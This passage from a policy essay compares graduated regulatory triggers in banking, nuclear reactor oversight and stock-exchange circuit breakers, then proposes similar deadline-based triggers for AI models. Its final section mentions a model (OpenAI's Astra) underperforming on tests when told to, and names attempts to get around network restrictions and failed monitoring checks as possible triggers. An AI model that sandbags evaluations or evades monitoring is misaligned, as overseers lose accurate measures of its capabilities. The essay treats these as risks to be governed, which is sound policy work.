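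On 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's parent company announced that it had sold other securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers asked to withdraw about $42 billion the next day and another $100 billion the day after, when California's regulator closed the bank. The FDIC first estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $20 billion, then revised it to $16.1 billion, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The system gives banks 45 days to write a plan, so it could do little about a two-day run.

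Examiners had raised concerns about the bank's access to cash since 2018, but the Federal Reserve did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022. The Federal Reserve began an informal enforcement action in July 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed.

The asset threshold for closer bank supervision also worked badly. A dedicated team supervises banks more closely once their average assets reach $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank first exceeded $100 billion in December 2020, but the Federal Reserve did not start staffing the team until the bank's four-quarter average passed that level in June 2021. The team was not complete until August 2022. Under a planning model designed for small community banks, the recommended time for examining the bank's liquidity (its ability to meet withdrawals) in 2019 was 50 of the examiners' 4,870 hours. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector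 General found that officials had avoided preparing earlier partly because they did not want to appear to apply the stricter rules too soon.

GAO has asked Congress to add triggers based on factors other than capital, such as interest rate risk, concentrated assets and poor management. FDIC officials told GAO that such triggers would cost little to introduce and would help banks avoid the mistakes behind the 2023 failures, but that the next crisis might have different causes. Federal Reserve officials defended a flexible approach to enforcement, saying that specific criteria could leave examiners less room to respond to new risks.

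The Federal Reserve had plenty of flexibility in this case and still acted too slowly, so there is a stronger argument for adding flexibility to fixed rules than for replacing the rules with it. Regulators can already treat a bank as if it were in the next category down when they find its practices unsafe, although they cannot move it into the bottom category this way. The FDIC told GAO that it had used another power, to enforce standards unrelated to capital, only three times since January 2018. Congress had not added new triggers by February 2026, and in August the Federal Reserve was still reviewing its procedures, according to GAO.

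### The reactor action matrix

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects commercial reactors. In 2000, it replaced a system that critics considered subjective with one that ties the NRC's response to colour-coded results. These results come from inspectors' findings and from indicators that operators report, such as unplanned shutdowns.

For many findings, the colour depends on how much the problem raises the estimated yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means an increase of less than 1 in a million, white up to 1 in 100,000, yellow up to 1 in 10,000, and red anything higher. The NRC then uses a table called the action matrix, which in simplified form looks like this:

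| Column | Typical reason | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results green | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One or two white results | Inspection of how the operator fixed the problem |
| 3 | Three white results in one area, or one yellow | Broader inspection of the causes |
| 4 | Several yellow results, one red, or long-lasting problems | Inspection of the whole plant's performance; possible orders |
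| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The plant may not operate |

Most of these steps increase scrutiny without limiting how the reactor runs. They are largely automatic once the NRC has settled on a colour, but inspectors and operators can argue over it for months. A plant's owner may also decide that keeping it open is not worth the expense. The owner of the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts announced its closure in October 2015, weeks after the NRC moved it to column 4, and blamed low revenues and rising costs.

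In a 2006 review, GAO judged that the NRC's oversight had improved but that the agency had been slow to get better at spotting early signs of decline. Of more than 4,000 inspection findings over five years, 97% were green. Some of that reflects good performance, but when nearly every finding gets the same colour, the ratings give little warning of which plants are getting worse.

The most serious failure of this kind happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The NRC regarded the plant as a good performer until March 2002. That month, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold back the high-pressure water.

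The NRC had come close to shutting the plant down months earlier. Its staff were worried about cracks in similar reactors, so they wanted the operator to inspect the lid by the end of 2001 and drafted an order to require it. The operator asked to wait until the end of March, and the two sides agreed on mid-February, with extra precautions until then. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown, but the agency's chairman disputed this.

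This is a clear case of substitution, because officials had drafted an order to shut the plant down completely before they accepted the milder measure. No accident followed, but the NRC did not know about the hole when it allowed the plant to run for six more weeks.

No reactor reached column 5 in the matrix's first two decades. The NRC handles plants that are already shut down for serious problems through a separate process, so it may have kept reactors closed without placing them in column 5. The column could have stayed empty because the earlier steps worked or because officials were reluctant to use the last one, and the matrix alone is not enough to tell which.

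### Circuit breakers on stock exchanges

American exchanges introduced market-wide circuit breakers after the crash of October 1987. Under the current rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. Neither pause applies in the last 35 minutes of the trading day. Trading ends for the day if the fall reaches 20%.

Circuit breakers have two advantages over the banking and reactor systems. The index is up to date to the second, and nobody has to decide whether to act. But the index shows only how far prices have fallen, not why, so a baseless panic triggers the same pause as a justified response to bad news.

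The 7% breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On 16 March, the index closed about 12% down, just short of the 13% step. The exchanges have never used that step or the 20% step.

China introduced its own version in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause at 5% and closure for the day at 7%. On the first trading day, 4 January, the market reached the 7% limit within about six minutes of reopening after the pause. On 7 January, it fell 5% soon after opening and reached 7% a minute or two after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the system that evening, after four days of trading.

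#### Whether traders rush towards a threshold

A trader who expects a circuit breaker to close the market may sell early to avoid being trapped. Those sales push the price closer to the threshold, which gives other traders the same reason to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). The model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), by Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, also predicts that a breaker makes the price more likely to reach the threshold once it gets near.

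Evidence from actual markets is mixed. Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which at the time stopped any share from moving more than 7% in a day. They found that prices rose faster as they approached the upper limit, but found only weak evidence that prices fell faster as they approached the lower one. The limits applied to each share separately, so a trader who could not sell one share could still sell others.

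A working group of American exchanges and financial firms examined the four trading pauses of March 2020 and found no sign of a magnet effect. This finding calls for some caution because the group's members had helped run the system. The events were also a limited test, because three of the pauses came within minutes of the opening and left traders little time to rush to sell before trading stopped.

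China's regulator blamed the magnet effect for its own system's failure. The speed of the second fall on both days fits that explanation, but there was also bad news about manufacturing and the currency that week, and investors expected a ban on sales by large shareholders to expire. Two days of trading are too few to separate these causes. The gap between the steps was only two percentage points, compared with six in the United States. This probably made matters worse, since traders who came back after the first pause knew that a small further fall would close the market.

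### Graduated triggers where measurement is weaker

AI developers have no measure as good as any of these. Bank regulators could check their ratios against hundreds of failures, and reactor engineers have long records of how pumps and valves break down, but capability tests have no comparable record. The model being tested may also distort the result, as OpenAI's Astra could when testers told it to underperform. An automatic rule based on such a test will sometimes restrict a harmless model and sometimes miss a dangerous one.

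This favours leaving the decision to people, but discretion has a poor record in banking and at Davis-Besse, where officials knew about problems and waited. They were under pressure much like what Karnofsky described at Anthropic. An AI company has even more reason to wait, because it would be restricting its own product.

The 90-day rule in banking is a useful compromise. It makes a takeover the default, requires written reasons and a second agency's agreement for anything milder, and sets an expiry date on the milder measure. It does not require regulators to measure danger perfectly or to close every failing bank. The expiry date addresses substitution because it prevents an intermediate response from quietly becoming permanent.

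Suppose the invented company Alder used its ninety-day limited release while engineers repaired its filters. Under a rule modelled on banking, that access would end on day 90 if the filters still fell short, unless Alder explained in writing why it should continue and an outside body agreed. Each further renewal would need the same explanation and agreement. After about 270 days, release would stop altogether unless the outside body certified that the remaining risk was acceptable. Alder could still choose a milder response, but it could no longer extend one by doing nothing.

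The deadline would help only if it started early enough. At banks, capital fell only after trouble had begun, and a test of a finished model may also come late if staff have already been using the model for months. Several measures would be safer than one, with the worst result deciding the response, as with capital ratios. Besides test scores, a rule could count attempts to get around network restrictions, failed monitoring checks and successful jailbreaks. Regulators would also need staff in place before a model crossed the threshold. Silicon Valley Bank's dedicated team was not fully staffed until seven months before the bank failed, and AI companies may release several models in that time.

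Fixed thresholds might also cause a rush in AI. A developer that expected a limit on training runs could start a large run just before the limit took effect, or publish a model's weights while that was still allowed. Nobody can recall published weights, whereas traders can buy back shares they sold in a panic. A rule that covers weights would therefore have to apply as soon as a model comes near the threshold.

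Some triggers need very little measurement. In August 2023, the FDIC told its examiners to consider enforcement action whenever a bank had left a serious concern uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any decision not to act. GAO found that under this rule, examiners would have had to consider action against Signature Bank as early as 2019. The FDIC did not act until the day before the bank failed in March 2023. A similar rule for AI would restrict a model if its developer had not fixed a known security flaw within, say, 60 days. An auditor could check this from a dated list of open flaws, even if nobody could agree on how dangerous the model was.
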